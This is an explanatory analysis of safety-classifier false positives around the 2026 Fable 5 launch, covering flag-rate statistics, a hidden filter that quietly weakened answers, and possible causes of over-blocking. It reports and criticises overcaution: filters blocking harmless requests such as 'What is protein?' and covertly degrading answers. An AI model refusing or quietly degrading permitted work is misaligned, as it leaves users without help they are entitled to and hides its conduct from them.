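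A low overall flag rate is just as ambiguous. At 0.05%, the final system of Cunningham and colleagues would flag 500 queries in a million. If the filter caught 95% of prohibited queries and 400 of the million were prohibited, 76% of the flags would be correct. With the same catch rate but only ten prohibited queries, about 2% of the flags would be correct. The published rate fits both cases, though the false refusal rate can't be much above 0.05% in either.

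### The launch of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, which has some filters lifted, went to selected organisations. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on its answers. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the system sends flagged requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user when it does so.

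That applies to Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the programming interface blocks flagged requests by default, with a stated reason, unless the developer sets up a fallback. The same false flag can therefore leave one person with a somewhat weaker answer and another with none.

Anthropic announced that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the flagged requests would be harmless. It had tuned the filters cautiously and temporarily sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. In the system card, it writes that it prioritised robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and that it would improve precision afterwards. The underlying model rarely refused harmless requests in Anthropic's own tests, so the filters are the more likely source of the complaints that followed.

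Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives a first-hand account of asking Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch and getting the weaker model. Fable answered the question normally by the time the article appeared. In *Anthropic Released Fable 5*, another user describes asking for a summary of a public article and also getting the weaker model.

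The story that Fable blocked a greeting is harder to assess. The headline of The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* applies Anthropic's figure for all fallbacks to a single word. If a greeting did trigger a filter, the surrounding text may have been the cause, since Anthropic's earlier filters take the whole conversation as input, including any system prompt.

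A further filter covered help with developing frontier language models, and at first users couldn't see it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the filter made Fable's answers less effective, for instance by modifying the prompt, instead of switching models. After protests, Anthropic made the filter visible. It apologised in a statement to Fortune (2026) and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. While the filter was hidden, user reports would have missed almost all of its mistakes, because users couldn't tell when it had flagged their requests.

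Anthropic estimated that the hidden filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, the filter would affect about 30% of their requests, so the overall average would greatly understate its effect on them.

### Sessions and requests

Anthropic gave Fable's flag rate per session, whereas Cunningham and colleagues gave theirs per query. If each request has the same independent chance q of a flag, the chance of at least one flag in a session of n requests is

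1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Requests per session | Sessions flagged if q = 0.05% | Value of q that would flag 5% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.51% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.051% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 0.0051% |

The two published rates can't be compared directly, because 0.05% is a share of requests and just under 5% is a share of sessions. They could describe equally sensitive filters if every session had about 100 requests. Fable's filters almost certainly flag a larger share of requests because they cover far more subjects, but these figures are not enough to calculate the difference.

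Long sessions are common when a model works as an agent. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a personal blog post, notes that a single run can involve hundreds of calls over several hours, and each call might set off a filter. If an agent stops at the first block, its developer will care how likely a run is to finish, and an average that includes many short chats is a poor measure of that.

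The formula also doesn't account for flags clustering in particular sessions. A biologist's session in which the filters flag all thirty questions counts once, the same as a session with one flag in thirty. A session rate can therefore make heavy interference with a few users look like minor interference with many.

Detection rates also depend on whether they are counted by run or by turn. In 410 test runs in which the model tried to exploit software vulnerabilities, Fable's filters flagged 407 (99%), after an average of 27 turns. Counted by turn, the filters let through most of the work before the flag, although many of those turns may have been harmless on their own.

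### Changes after the launch

Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable. The company had since rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, prepared new training data and retrained the filter. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The system still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

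Anthropic also described a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless but that the filter blocks out of caution. The August announcement counts these blocks as false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, uses "false positives" for requests that the classifier "is not intended to block", which seems to exclude the margin.

The difference matters because Fable 5.1 has a wider margin for cybersecurity. The card reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Under the September definition, that could be true even if the filters now blocked more harmless requests, as long as the additional blocked requests fell inside the margin. Fable 5.1 permits searches for vulnerabilities in source code, so it may well be more useful in practice, but the card's summary gives no flag rate that would show whether the filters block fewer harmless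 requests overall. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that users already wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. His concern is missed violations rather than false refusals.

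### Why Fable flagged harmless requests

Deliberately broad rules are the best-supported explanation for why filters flag ordinary requests, at least in biology, because Anthropic says it chose them. If the rules cover almost all biology, a filter that flags "What is protein?" has applied them correctly. The user is just as frustrated, but natural phrasing isn't the cause, because a filter trained on perfectly realistic requests would have flagged the question too. The 2025 filters had a similar rule about codes. They had to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the message said, so they would have flagged a pupil practising a simple substitution code.

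Broad rules don't fully explain the flag on the protein question, though. Fable answered the question normally within days, but Anthropic didn't announce the new biology rules until August. The company may have adjusted a threshold or made an exception in the meantime, or the original flag may have been a fault.

A low threshold probably also contributed. Anthropic says it tuned the filters conservatively, and the 44% refusal rate of the early 2025 version shows how many requests a cautious filter can refuse. A software fault is another possible cause. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, an implementation error let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after a filter had flagged the answer. The opposite kind of error could block a harmless message.

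The case for generated training data as a cause is more indirect. To train Fable's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic collected prohibited exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and added attacks from automated systems. It also gave extra weight to long agent tasks. A filter trained on this data could learn to treat long technical sessions as suspicious, unless the harmless examples included plenty of them. The card's account of the training data doesn't describe the harmless examples. A shortcut could plausibly arise this way, but no public experiment shows that it did.

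The 85% improvement in biology doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed, because Anthropic changed the rules and the training data together. Anthropic could separate their effects by relabelling the old examples under the new rules, training one filter on those and another on the new examples, and setting both to catch the same share of violations. Any difference in false flags would then come from the examples. Other guard developers already publish ablations of their data sources, so this kind of test isn't unusual.

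For the flags that users have already seen, different evidence would help with each cause:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Broad rules | Reviewers find that the rules in force that day covered the flagged request |
| Low threshold | The request scored only just above the threshold, and a higher one would miss few extra violations |
| Software fault | The same filter, run again on the same conversation, doesn't flag it |
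| Training data | The rules permit the request but the score is high, and it falls after retraining with natural harmless requests |

Anthropic has most of the data needed for this. It keeps all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days, partly to identify and reduce false positives. Reviewers could sort a random sample of 1,000 flagged requests into these groups and publish only the counts, to avoid revealing anyone's messages. If a fifth of the sample fell outside the rules, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. Combined with flag rates per request and per subject, the counts would show how often ordinary users run into each kind of mistake.
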